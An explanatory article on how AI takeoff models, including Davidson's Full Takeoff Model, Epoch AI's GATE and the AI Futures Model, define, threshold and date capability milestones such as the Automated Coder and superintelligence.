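# How AI takeoff models define, date and test capability milestones such as superintelligence

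## What a takeoff model is and what a milestone does in it

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from economically important to far beyond human ability. A takeoff model is a computer simulation of how fast AI improves once AI systems do part of the work of AI research. Forecasters build these models to estimate when AI will reach milestones, which are named and defined levels of ability. Examples include doing all of a company's programming and far surpassing the best human experts at nearly everything (superintelligence).

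The models differ but share one feedback loop. An AI company uses computing power ("compute") and its researchers' labour to find better algorithms, training methods and data. These software improvements produce more capable AI, which then does some of the research. Hardware can have a loop too, since AI can help design chips. Much of the recent work concentrates on software because that loop is faster. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains that a company can use an improved AI for research almost immediately, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites research speedups reported by AI companies as evidence that some version of the loop is already running, but adds that the field has no agreed measure of how much of the research AI has automated.

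Thomas Kwa wrote the loop down in two equations, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026); METR is an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Let S be the efficiency of the software, C the compute, L the human research staff and f the share of research tasks that AI can do. Then

growth of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

Humans work only on the tasks that AI cannot yet do, so each of those tasks gets L / (1 − f) of their labour. Automating half the tasks doubles the labour on each remaining one, and automating 99% multiplies it by a hundred. The exponent α captures the diminishing returns to this extra labour. Kwa's assumptions put α between about 0.1 and 0.35. At 0.2, doubling the labour on every remaining task raises research output by only 15%. The exponent ζ does the same for compute. β represents ideas getting harder to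 find. If it is 0.5, software that has become 100 times more efficient needs 10 times the research to keep growing at the same percentage rate. The other equation completes the feedback loop by making f rise along an S-shaped curve, from near 0 towards 1, as the product C × S grows.

That product, physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it, is called effective compute. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, gives the example that one computing operation with 2025 software is worth perhaps ten with 2020 software. Effective compute grows so much that modellers count it in factors of ten, or orders of magnitude (OOMs). By Davidson's figures, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training as GPT-2, which is roughly 2.5 OOMs. Effective compute is both convenient and contested because it places every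 AI, present or future, on a single scale.

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model simulates software, chips, spending and the wider economy to estimate how long AI takes to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate 100%. *GATE* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, models how investment becomes effective compute, how that compute automates tasks, and how the automation affects the world economy. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called AI 2027, supported by two models. One forecasts the date of a "superhuman coder". The other, described in Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), forecasts the time from there to superintelligence. That December, the group replaced both with a single simulation, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which has 33 parameters. Kwa's model, a deliberate simplification of it, has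 eight.

### The curve and the threshold

A single run of any of these models produces a curve of effective compute, or some other quantity, year by year. The curve doesn't mark when superintelligence arrives, so someone has to choose a threshold, the level at which the milestone counts as reached, and read off the year in which the curve crosses it.

If a milestone lies 6 OOMs of effective compute above today's best AI and effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year, the milestone is six years away. If the modeller has misjudged the threshold and it lies 8 OOMs up, the milestone is eight years away, so an error of 2 OOMs in the threshold makes the predicted date two years too early. Davidson's first rough estimate uses the same calculation, dividing a distance of 4 OOMs by an average speed of 0.5 OOMs a year to get eight years.

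Growth may not be steady, though. Each OOM may take less time than the one before if AI speeds up research, or more if companies run short of money or chips. The table uses the same invented example. In every case the first OOM takes one year, and only the pace after that varies.

| Time for each further OOM | Years to 4 OOMs | Years to 6 OOMs | Years to 8 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% longer than the last | 5.4 | 9.9 | 16.5 |
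| The same | 4.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| 10% shorter than the last | 3.4 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| 20% shorter than the last | 3.0 | 3.7 | 4.2 |

When each OOM takes 20% less time than the last, moving the threshold from 6 to 8 OOMs delays the milestone by less than six months. No threshold, however high, is more than five years away, because the shrinking steps never add up to more than that. The model therefore predicts infinite progress within five years. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) discusses an earlier model with the same property, whose makers treat the infinite progress as the point where their model breaks down. Even for thresholds well short of infinity, raising the threshold can add very little time. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, host Daniel Filan suggested to Lifland, one of the AI 2027 forecasters, that near such an asymptote, raising the bar for a superhuman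 coder a thousandfold adds a few seconds. Lifland agreed, but said it depends on how strongly growth accelerates.

If acceleration is only 10% per OOM, misjudging the threshold by the same amount still shifts the milestone's date by a year. Getting the acceleration wrong, at 10% instead of 20%, also shifts it by a year when the threshold stays at 6 OOMs. With fast acceleration, the date depends less on where the threshold is and more on the shape of the curve, which is no easier to know.

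The row for slowing growth also matters for real forecasts. Davidson calculated that if humans do all the research, companies first gain about 0.7 OOMs a year, partly by shifting more of the world's chips into their largest training run, and then about 0.4 once they have no more chips to shift. At those rates, a distance of 2 OOMs takes two or three years and 4 OOMs takes about eight. In the Full Takeoff Model, which includes more of the bottlenecks, the same 4 OOMs take around 12 years without help from AI and around 5 with it. Lifland told AXRP that growth in both compute and research staff will slow a lot in the 2030s if AI has not automated much by then, and gave this as a reason the late end of the forecast stretches so far.

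### What the words mean, where the line goes, when the curve gets there

The forecast "AI will automate coding by 2028" combines three questions: what "automate coding" means, which value of which variable in the model represents it, and when the simulated curve reaches that value. People can agree on any one of these and disagree on the others, and the forecast date can move by more than a year even when the milestone stays the same.

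The AI Futures Project's milestone for coding is the Automated Coder, an AI for which a leading company would rather lose all its human coders than stop using AI for coding. The group places this milestone on a capability curve using the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had set the threshold at tasks of three years with 80% success. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in early 2026 Kokotajlo, impressed by a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, cut the threshold to one year and the estimated doubling time of the horizon from 5.5 months to 4. The median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, although its verbal definition did not change. By a rough estimate, a threshold a third as high is reached about one and a half doublings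 sooner, or six to nine months at a steady pace, so the lower threshold cannot account for the whole shift of a year and a half.

By August the AI Futures Project had added other variables for the same milestone, including coding uplift (how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it) and the annual revenue of the leading AI company. These gave dates close to those from the time horizon. The agreement is mildly reassuring, though the same few people chose the parameters each time.

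A badly placed threshold can also make a milestone unreachable. In Kwa's model, the automated share of research approaches 100% but never reaches it, so full automation has no date and Kwa sets the threshold at 99% instead. The AI Futures Model uses a similar S-shaped curve for coding but lets it level off at 105%, which is meaningless as a share, so that the curve passes 100% at a finite level of capability. Two models can therefore agree closely about the next ten years while only one of them gives a date for full automation. A model also can't date a milestone that none of its variables represent. Davidson lists an AI's awareness of its own situation and superhuman persuasion among the abilities that the framework cannot date.

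### From one curve to a range of dates

A single run uses one value for each parameter, and nobody knows those values. Scott Alexander, explaining Davidson's work on the blog Astral Codex Ten, counts sixteen main parameters and fifty additional ones, each at best an educated guess. Modellers handle this uncertainty with Monte Carlo sampling. They give each parameter a range of plausible values, pick one at random from each range, run the simulation, record when the curve crosses the threshold, and repeat. The recorded dates form a distribution. Half of the runs cross the threshold before the median date, and an 80% interval leaves out the earliest and latest tenths.

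These intervals can be very wide. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 2025 simulation assumed a superhuman coder in March 2027 and no further growth in training compute. Its median date for superintelligence was April 2028, but its 80% interval ran from June 2027 to after 2100. Quoting only the median misleadingly presents this result as a prediction for spring 2028.

When a few runs are very slow, subtracting one median date from another does not give the typical length of takeoff. Lifland told AXRP that the median dates for the Automated Coder and for AI that matches top human experts at virtually everything were three years apart, yet the median time from one to the other was about 1.25 years. Both figures are right. Suppose AI automates coding after 2, 5 and 12 years in three runs, and the later milestone comes another 1, 5 and 1 years after that. The median for coding is 5 years and the median for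 the later milestone is 10, but the median gap is 1.

Forecasters also adjust a model's output before giving their own forecasts. Davidson's simulation gave a median of 2.9 years from 20% to 100% of tasks, with an 80% interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years. Davidson then used judgment to allow for sudden breakthroughs and for delays in training and deployment that the model leaves out, which gave a median of 3 years and an interval of 0.3 to 20. In December 2025, Lifland moved the model's median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid 2032, mostly because of possible mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. Lifland also forecast a faster takeoff after that milestone than the simulation produced, raising the chance of superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%. In August 2026, another of the group's forecasters thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January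 2030 was too confident and cut it to 60%.

Forecasters use judgement before running a simulation as well as after it. Alexander suspected that people who forecast human-level AI revise their parameters, not necessarily on purpose, until the result matches the prevailing mood. He was less suspicious of Davidson's takeoff length, because there was no prevailing mood about that. The AI Futures Project concedes in its August update that such a bias is possible. Its forecasters tried not to look at results while choosing values, except that Lifland had seen the output of a simplified uplift model before setting the numbers for uplift. Only some of the group's earlier forecasts allowed for political delay. The update resolves this ambiguity by assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If a milestone comes two years late because a government held the companies back, the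 delay does not by itself count against the forecast.

The length of takeoff depends on where a forecaster sets its start and end, and Davidson knows of no very principled way to choose them. In Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, takeoff runs from human-level AI to superintelligence. Davidson measures from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do 100%, because he sees more disagreement about the period before human level. The AI Futures Project measures from the automation of coding to superintelligence. Davidson's best guess was three years from 20% to 100% and then less than a year to superintelligence, so the same forecast gives a takeoff of three years by his definition and under a year by Bostrom's. Lifland's median of two years, as given to AXRP, is not directly comparable with either figure, because it covers a period that starts when AI can replace programmers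 but perhaps not researchers, and ends well past Davidson's endpoint.

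## Milestones set by the share of human work that AI can do

Davidson defines takeoff as the time from AI that could "readily" automate 20% of the cognitive tasks people are paid to do, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate 100% of them. Interpreting almost any word in this definition differently gives a different date.

A cognitive task is any part of a job that somebody could in principle do remotely, or that the human brain does. That covers nearly all office work and a good deal of work that looks manual. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* gives the example of a plumber, whose cognitive tasks include seeing and hearing the problem, choosing a plan and deciding what to do from one second to the next, but not physically turning the spanner.

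A task's weight is the share of all earnings that people earn while doing it. Suppose an economy has two workers who work for the same number of hours. One earns $100 an hour and spends a quarter of the time writing reports, and the other earns $20 an hour and spends half the time on it. Report writing then has a weight of (25 + 10) / 120, or 29%. An hour of a surgeon's thinking therefore has more weight than an hour of a clerk's, and unpaid work has zero weight.

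"Readily" adds the conditions that organisations would find it profitable to do the engineering and rearrange their work so that AI could take over the task, and that they could finish within a year if they made it one of their priorities. An AI that writes good presentations only from plans that staff have laboriously formatted for it may fail this test. Tasks count whether or not organisations actually use AI for them, so if every hospital refused to use a capable AI, the hospital tasks that it could readily take over would still count.

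Davidson also separates performing a task from automating it. AI can perform a task once it is good enough, but can automate it only when there is also enough compute to run the copies needed to replace everyone who does it. If people write a billion emails a day, AI must be able to write more than a billion of similar quality. The amount of work to replace can also grow, because people freed from email may move to programming, which AI would then have to replace too. Davidson defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks, whether as one system or as many working together. Full automation requires both AGI and enough compute to run the copies. With Davidson's best-guess numbers, compute for copies would not delay full automation, since there would be enough to run about ten trillion AGIs by the time a company had trained one. If AGI turns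 out to take little compute to train, it could arrive when much less compute is available, and there might not be enough to run the copies.

Davidson says the choice of 20% is fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes such as self-driving vehicles could take AI to 5%, and by 50% it might already have transformed the economy. World output was about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it went to labour, so AI that did 20% of that work would be worth around $10 trillion a year, and AI that did 1% would be worth about $500 billion. Estimates of the AI market at the time ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, from which Davidson inferred that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. That inference is shaky because sales reflect only the AI that customers already use, while the definition also counts AI they could put to use with a year's effort.

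### Three admitted weaknesses

The share of human work that AI can do is hard to measure because nobody has a list of all cognitive tasks and what each one pays, and tests of AI cover narrow skills. The *Takeoff speeds report* acknowledges that such capability measures risk being "made-up concepts derived from a growth model but not grounded in reality".

The set of tasks also changes over time. Davidson uses the tasks that existed in 2020, but people will invent new kinds of work, and AI may be bad at some of them. AI could then be able to do 100% of the 2020 tasks without having automated everything, although the model treats the two as the same. To compensate, Davidson makes automated tasks lose importance faster in the model and chooses a compute requirement for AGI that covers the new tasks too. This is circular, because the new tasks that exist depend on when AGI arrives, which the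 model is supposed to forecast.

The milestones also leave open how much the AI costs to run. The argument for ignoring this cost is that computing power equal to a human brain's was already cheaper than many workers' wages. A standard estimate is that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) per second. A chip that did about a tenth of that rented for $1 an hour, so matching the brain cost about $10 an hour. The *Takeoff speeds report* acknowledges that the first AI able to do a valuable task might be very expensive to run, with the price falling later. In that case, the date when automation becomes profitable is more meaningful than the date when AI can first do the task.

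### Why not use economic growth?

GDP is an obvious alternative because statisticians already measure it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In a slow takeoff, AI would have a large and visible effect for some years before it had an extreme one.

The *Takeoff speeds report* turns this into a ratio between successive doubling times. If world output doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. The report counts ratios of 4 or more as fast and 2 or less as slow. The five doublings since 1913 all had ratios below 2, and the four between 1100 and 1913 had ratios between 2 and 3. For AI, Davidson expected a couple of ratios of 3 or 4 before they settled slightly below 2, and gave a more than 20% chance that one would exceed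 8. He also reports a simpler measure, the time annual growth takes to rise from 5% to 20%, at which point he expects people to be struggling to keep up. World growth has recently been about 3%, and at the time of writing it had last passed 5% in 2006.

Anyone can look up whether GDP has crossed a threshold, which isn't true of the share of tasks AI can do, and GDP tends to move with military power and technological progress. Davidson nevertheless prefers the share of tasks, because AI could become vastly more capable while GDP barely moved, or moved years later. Building a house, for example, takes materials and machinery as well as good planning. Davidson's self-described wild guess is that unlimited AGIs with no additional equipment would raise GDP only about sixfold, but would raise progress in hardware research about a hundredfold. Regulation could hold back the economic effect further,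 so dangerous abilities might exist long before they showed up in growth figures. A GDP forecast therefore requires everything a capability forecast does, plus assumptions about equipment, regulation and the effort of adopting AI.

### The effective FLOP gap

To simulate the milestone, Davidson had to assign it an amount of compute. His central figure for 100% of tasks is 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He got this by raising the estimate in Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report by one OOM, because AGI is a higher bar than the one Cotra used. The effective FLOP gap is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI for 100% of cognitive tasks than for 20%. Davidson's best guess is 10^4, which puts the 20% threshold at 10^32 FLOP, though he considers gaps from about 1 to 8 OOMs plausible.

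Comparisons between AI systems suggest a gap of around 5 OOMs. After playing with GPT-2 and GPT-3, Davidson had the rough sense that once AI could do 20% of language tasks, two more improvements as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would be enough for it to do all of them. The *Takeoff speeds report* also uses Lukas Finnveden's extrapolations of GPT models' benchmark scores, in which the first benchmark passes 90% about 4 or 5 OOMs before the last. The true gap could be wider, because paid work varies more than benchmarks, which researchers choose to be suitably hard for the language models of the day.

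Evidence from brains suggests a smaller gap, of 2 OOMs of training compute. From studies of brain volume and IQ, Davidson estimated that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points. Twenty-four such increases make a brain ten times larger and add about 110 points, which he thinks is enough to go from less than 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. If training compute rises with the square of model size, a model ten times larger needs a hundred times the compute. The *Takeoff speeds report* itself raises the best objection, which is that AI is far better at some tasks than others, so it can pick up many of them long before it matches people overall. Calculators, for example, can multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 can't do in their head.

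Handing part of a job to AI may be so awkward that companies wait until it can do nearly all of the job. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives an example with 100 small tasks, where each job requires 90 of them. If companies can't use AI in a job until it can do 80 of that job's 90 tasks, AI automates little for a long time and then takes over most jobs at about the same time.

All this is weak evidence for such an important number. In Davidson's sensitivity analysis, only the compute requirement for AGI has a larger effect on the length of takeoff.

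### How the share drives the simulation

At each time step, the Full Takeoff Model uses the effective compute of the largest training run to determine what share of tasks AI can do, then uses that share to calculate how much faster research and the economy move. Epoch AI coded the model and ran the simulations, and its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents a public playground where users can change the parameters.

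As in Kwa's model, people move to the tasks that remain, so automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by at least 1 / (1 − x). Output can rise further because AI does much more of the automated tasks, up to a limit that depends on how much the remaining human tasks constrain output. With Davidson's best guess for that constraint, the limit is 1 / (1 − x)^3. Automating 20% of tasks therefore multiplies output by between 1.25 and about 2, automating half by between 2 and 8, and automating three quarters by between 4 and 64. The same formula applies to research, which is also limited by equipment and experiments that neither people nor AI can replace.

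The model also uses this share to set when investment accelerates. Once AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, the world "wakes up" to its value. Annual growth in research spending then rises from about 4% to 17% for hardware and from 20% to 25% for software, and the fraction of the world's chips used in the largest training run triples every year until it reaches a cap. Davidson calls these assumptions "hacky".

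The model's code derives all its automation thresholds from T, the compute needed to automate 100% of tasks, and the gap, which is the ratio of T to the compute needed for 20%. If u is the seventh root of the gap, automating 50% of tasks requires T / u^4, 20% requires T / u^7, 10% requires T / u^8.5 and 5% requires T / u^9.5. Automation starts from zero at T / u^10.5. The model interpolates between these thresholds on a logarithmic scale.

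If the gap is 4 OOMs, each unit is 4/7 of an OOM, which gives the first column of thresholds below. The other two columns show the thresholds if the last tasks are much harder.

| Share of tasks | Top 10^36, gap 10^4 | Top 10^39, gap 10^7 | Top 10^39, gap 10^7, lower rungs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10^36 | 10^39 | 10^39 |
| 50% | 10^33.7 | 10^35 | 10^36.7 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 10^32 | 10^32 |
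| 10% | 10^31.1 | 10^30.5 | 10^31.1 |
| 5% | 10^30.6 | 10^29.5 | 10^30.6 |
| Start of automation | 10^30 | 10^28.5 | 10^30 |

### Harder last tasks make the early ones easier

A forecaster might accept Davidson's figure for 20% but come to believe that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute than he thought, perhaps because they require a more demanding kind of training. Raising the top threshold to 10^39 and the gap to 10^7 keeps the 20% threshold at 10^32, as intended, but lowers the 5% threshold from 10^30.6 to 10^29.5. The compute requirement for easy tasks falls to less than a tenth of its earlier value, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about them.

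The seventh root causes this. The 20% threshold stays fixed, but each order of magnitude added to the gap lowers the 5% threshold by 9.5/7 − 1, or about 0.36 orders of magnitude. The 6% threshold also falls, so the wake-up in investment comes about 2.5 years sooner.

The reverse case is just as odd. Suppose a forecaster assumes that a clever trick would turn AI that can do 20% of tasks into AGI with almost no extra compute. The training compute needed for AGI then falls to about 10^32, a ten-thousandth of the earlier figure, and the compute needed for lesser milestones rises to nearly the same level. But the wake-up comes three years later, and AGI arrives only a little over a year earlier.

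The last column of the table shows one repair, which ties the lower thresholds to the 20% threshold. The threshold for 10% of tasks is 0.139 times the 20% threshold, the one for 5% is 0.037 times, and automation starts at 0.01 times. The 50% threshold becomes 0.00508 × top + 0.99492 × (top / gap). These constants reproduce Davidson's own thresholds at his best guess, so the two sets of thresholds differ only when the inputs change. With harder last tasks, the wake-up no longer moves, and takeoff lasts 11 years instead of about 8.6. With the clever trick, AGI comes 3.4 years sooner instead of one.

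Davidson replies that if tasks lie close together above 20%, we should, other things being equal, expect them to lie closer together below 20% too. This is a fair reason to keep some link between the two ranges, which the repair removes entirely, but it doesn't show that the original link has the right strength. Davidson expected the distance from about 1% to 20% to be at least roughly as large as the distance from 20% to 100%. In his code it is less than half as large, since only 2 OOMs separate the very start of automation from 20%. Widening the spacing below 20% to match his stated view makes AGI arrive a little over two years earlier.

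One of the best-known conclusions from Davidson's model is that, for a given difficulty of AGI, a slower takeoff means AGI arrives sooner, because a wide gap lets weaker AI start speeding up research earlier. This holds in the model if only the gap changes, but whatever slows takeoff in reality may alter other inputs too. If AI is slow to spread because it fits badly into human work, it will probably also be a poor substitute for human researchers, and companies may not pay for models that need a lot of compute to run. Widening the gap to 10^7 while also strengthening the research bottleneck and removing the option of giving AI more thinking time in place of training makes takeoff slower and AGI later.

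### From eight years to three

Davidson's rough calculation of eight years and his best-guess simulation of about five both assume a gap of 4 OOMs. The Monte Carlo median is shorter, at about three years, for two reasons. First, when sampling parameters for 10,000 runs, Davidson redrew any set that implied AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This excluded many wide gaps, cutting the median gap to 3.3 OOMs and the median takeoff to about four years. Second, he allowed for the chance that AI research is easier to automate than other work, which shortened the median by roughly another year. The first step relies on the inference from AI sales. If AI in 2023 could in fact have readily automated several per cent of tasks, that step excluded gaps that it should have kept.

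In most runs where takeoff lasts less than a year, the gap is small and the company can still shift many more chips into the largest training run, so it can cross the gap mainly by spending more. When the start and end of takeoff both refer to tasks in software and hardware research, the median rises to 4.3 years because takeoff starts earlier. When Davidson lowered the median requirement for AGI from 10^36 to about 10^31, median takeoff fell to 1.7 years, and the median date for automating all cognitive tasks moved from 2043 to 2033.

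### GATE's straight line

*GATE* borrows the FLOP gap but replaces the ladder with a straight line. Let C be effective compute, T the amount needed for every task, Δ the gap in OOMs and f₀ the share already automated at the start. Below T / 10^Δ the share stays at f₀, and above T it is 100%. In between,

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log(T / 10^Δ)) / Δ

with logarithms to base 10. By default T is 10^36.5 and f₀ is 10%. The gap is 55% of the distance from the largest training run at the start of 2025, about 5 × 10^25, to T. That works out at 6 OOMs. Automation therefore stays at 10% until about 10^30.6 and then gains 15 percentage points with every OOM, passing 20% at 10^31.2 and 50% at 10^33.2.

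These thresholds are close to Davidson's, but the percentages mean different things. GATE counts all labour, including manual work, and its first 10% is automation that computers had achieved before the recent boom in AI. *GATE* derives that figure from the share of world output spent on compute, and checks it against research by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo on how automation changed the content of work between 1987 and 2017. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model starts from less than 1% in 2023, so an AI that can do "20% of tasks" represents much less progress in GATE than in his model.

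The straight line also avoids the ladder's odd behaviour. If T rises by 3 OOMs while the starting point stays fixed, the 20% threshold rises slightly, from 10^31.2 to 10^31.6. GATE also has no wake-up. It assumes a planner who invests to maximise long-run consumption and who, by default, knows in advance how much automation each amount of compute will bring. Real investors don't know this, so in an optional add-on the planner starts with several possible automation curves and learns which is right.

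*GATE* calculates how many AI copies can work on a task by dividing the compute available for running the task by the compute that one "digital worker" needs. This requirement rises from 10^15 FLOP a year for the easiest task to 10^24 for the hardest. The 10^28 FLOP that *GATE* assumes for 2025 would support ten trillion workers on the easiest task, or ten thousand on the hardest.

Using more compute to run an AI can make up for using less to train it. In GATE, each OOM of missing training compute can be offset by 2 OOMs of extra running compute, up to a limit of 5 OOMs extra. A training run of 10^34 FLOP, 2.5 OOMs below the official threshold, could therefore be enough for every task if someone is willing to pay the running costs. Davidson estimates a similar saving of 1 to 3 OOMs in training compute, which brings AGI forward by about five years in the best-guess case. His definition leaves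 the running cost open, which makes the training threshold uncertain.

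## Milestones set by replacing AI researchers and engineers

Davidson weights tasks by what people earn from them across the whole economy, so AI researchers count for very little. The United States spends about 20 times as much on other labour as on research and development (R&D), according to Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, and AI research is only a small part of R&D. An AI that replaced every AI researcher and did nothing else would stay far below Davidson's 20% threshold, even though it would improve itself without human help. Conversely, an AI could pass 20% by taking over call centres and bookkeeping but barely change the speed of AI research, except through the money it earned.

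Later models therefore set their milestones inside the leading AI company. In the AI Futures Model, these milestones mark changes in how AI progress behaves. Once AI can do all the coding, further gains in coding matter less and less, because the company runs short of compute for experiments. Progress then depends mostly on how well AI chooses experiments and learns from them. Once AI makes human researchers obsolete, people no longer slow the feedback loop.

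The capability level that forecasters choose for the Automated Coder also helps determine the share of coding that AI can do at every lower level. If they set it too high, simulated progress towards the milestone is too slow and the milestone comes too late.

### Will AI automate research before other work?

Two of Epoch AI's researchers, Erdil and Barnett, doubt that it will. Their main example is the medical scientist. They took 14 of the job's tasks from O*NET, an occupational survey, and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six, such as writing articles and grant applications, but for only one of the five most important. Other tasks include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. They then had the language model GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, and found that much of the work needs a physical presence or the ability to act independently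 on a computer. They argue that by the time AI can run long projects, coordinate with a team and carry out experiments, it will already have automated a large share of more routine jobs.

They also think research is less lucrative than the industry does. By their estimate, R&D has accounted for only about a fifth of US labour productivity growth since 1988, and much of the benefit goes to people outside the company that paid for it.

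Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that AI research requires a broad set of abilities that would carry over to other jobs. They still expect AI companies to automate it early, because the companies have an incentive to start there and easy access to data about the work, and because the job takes mainly cognitive skills. They add that coding has so far been one of the jobs most open to automation.

This reply is short, but medical science is a poor guide to AI research, because AI experiments are themselves computer programs. The point about benefits going elsewhere is also weaker for a company that uses its own improved models. The objection is still right that research requires persistence and coordination. An AI that loses track of a two-month project halfway through can't replace a researcher, even if the work needs no laboratory.

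Events since then suggest that coding will be automated early, but they don't settle whether research will be. The AI Futures Project notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning over $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, nine months after its release. Much of that presumably came from customers' ordinary software work, and Erdil and Barnett had predicted that the profit would be in automating ordinary work.

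Erdil and Barnett raise another doubt, about how much reaching the milestone would speed up AI progress. If research needs experiments as well as ideas, compute will soon limit what automated researchers can do, and progress will speed up much less than the AI 2027 forecasts assume.

### The superhuman coder

Kokotajlo and Lifland define a superhuman coder (SC) as an AI agent that can do the coding tasks in AI research 30 times as fast as an AI company's best coder. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human researchers, each at that speed, on 5% of its compute.

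They chose 5% because they expected AI companies to be spending roughly that much on automated research by that time. The company must be able to run this many agents but need not do so. An agent may consist of several copies of the model working together. In the AI 2027 scenario, the leading company has the equivalent of about 10 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that 5% of this would run 200,000 copies, which they treat as equal to 50,000 agents working at 30 times the speed of the best humans. That is about 30 agents for each of the roughly 1,700 researchers their projection implies the company would have.

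The speed condition requires the agent to finish tasks, on average, 30 times as fast as the company's best coder, however fast it "thinks". For example, a program that takes the coder a 40-hour week should take the agent an hour and twenty minutes. Time spent waiting for experiments doesn't count, and the agent can be less than 30 times as fast on some tasks. The agents must also be able to do the work of the company's other top coders, whose specialities differ, at the same relative speed.

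Coding here means programming, running and monitoring experiments, but not thinking them up or deciding which to run first. The first SC would have some skill at that too, though the AI 2027 forecasts differ on how much. Kokotajlo and Lifland's central assumption is that it would match a researcher at the 25th percentile of the company's staff. In *Timelines Forecast*, the companion piece that estimates when the SC will arrive, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) expect it to reach at least the 50th. They also require 30 agents for every research engineer, while Kokotajlo and Lifland require 30 for every researcher. A company with 1,000 researchers, 400 of them engineers, would therefore need 12,000 agents under Lifland and Jurkovic's definition and 30,000 under Kokotajlo and Lifland's.

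The requirements for speed and copies delay the milestone without adding anything to what the AI can do. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate this delay separately, starting from an AI that can already do the company's coding at human cost and speed. Lifland's median is 6.9 months, with an 80% interval of 1 to 48 months, and Jurkovic's is 6 months. Professional forecasters at the firm FutureSearch estimate 13.5 months. All these figures assume the 2024 pace of progress, so the delay would be shorter if AI had sped up research by then.

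### The Automated Coder

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project made the Automated Coder (AC) its main coding milestone. The short definition of an AC is an AI that a company would rather keep than its human coders. Under the technical definition, an AI qualifies if a present-day AI company could replace all its human coders with the AI and make progress at least as fast as it would with the coders and no AI. The company can spend 5% of its compute on running the AI.

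The AC is a much lower bar than the SC. For an SC, a company with 1,000 researchers who all write code must be able to run 30,000 agents, each 30 times as fast as its best coder, which is as much raw labour as 900,000 copies of that coder. An AC only has to match the 1,000 people the company already has, most of whom are not its best. A thousand agents working at an average employee's speed would be enough, as would a hundred much faster ones. The compute budget is 5% in both cases, so the SC has to get at least 900 times as much labour from the same chips. Lifland nevertheless describes the SC as only somewhat stronger than the AC, which makes sense if the extra speed and copies take months rather than years to achieve, as he estimated.

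Human coders may still add a lot when an AC arrives. The AI Futures Project expects them to work about 20 times as fast with AI as without it at that point. If the AI alone only just matches the human coders alone, dismissing them would cut the company's coding output by 95%. The group also says an AC could replace a company's entire coding staff. This is true in the sense that coding output would be no lower than before the company had AI, but the company could lose nearly all the increase since then.

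Ajeya Cotra defined three levels of automation in 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence. AI reaches "adequacy" in a field when it can make any progress at all with no people involved. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI would slow the work more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would speed it up. Machines have transformed farming without reaching even adequacy, since losing them would probably cut harvests by well over 90%, but losing the people would cut them by 100%. The AC is parity for coding. Cotra's own milestone, full automation of AI research, is stricter and requires that a leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%.

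### Research taste and the superhuman AI researcher

Research taste is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results. Faster coding gets an experiment running sooner, but researchers with better taste learn more from each one. The distinction matters most when compute is scarce, because a company with fast coders and poor taste will use its limited compute on experiments from which it learns little.

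Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who work or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much a company's research would speed up if all its researchers were as good as its best instead of its median. The median answer was a factor of 6.25. Research taste alone accounted for a factor of 3.25. The sample is small, but the answers suggest that an AI that only codes would lack much of what makes the best researchers valuable.

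As defined in April 2025, the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) does the whole job of the best human AI researcher, with the same 30-fold multipliers for speed and number of copies as the SC. *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* acknowledges misreading the term in an earlier critique, but still finds the forecast's very large speedups hard to accept.

The December 2025 version drops both multiples and tests coding and taste separately. A SAR must qualify as an AC using 5% of the company's compute. Using 1%, it must also match the taste of a human research staff in which everyone was as skilled as the company's top researcher. The share for taste is smaller because companies currently use more human labour for coding than for thinking up and choosing experiments.

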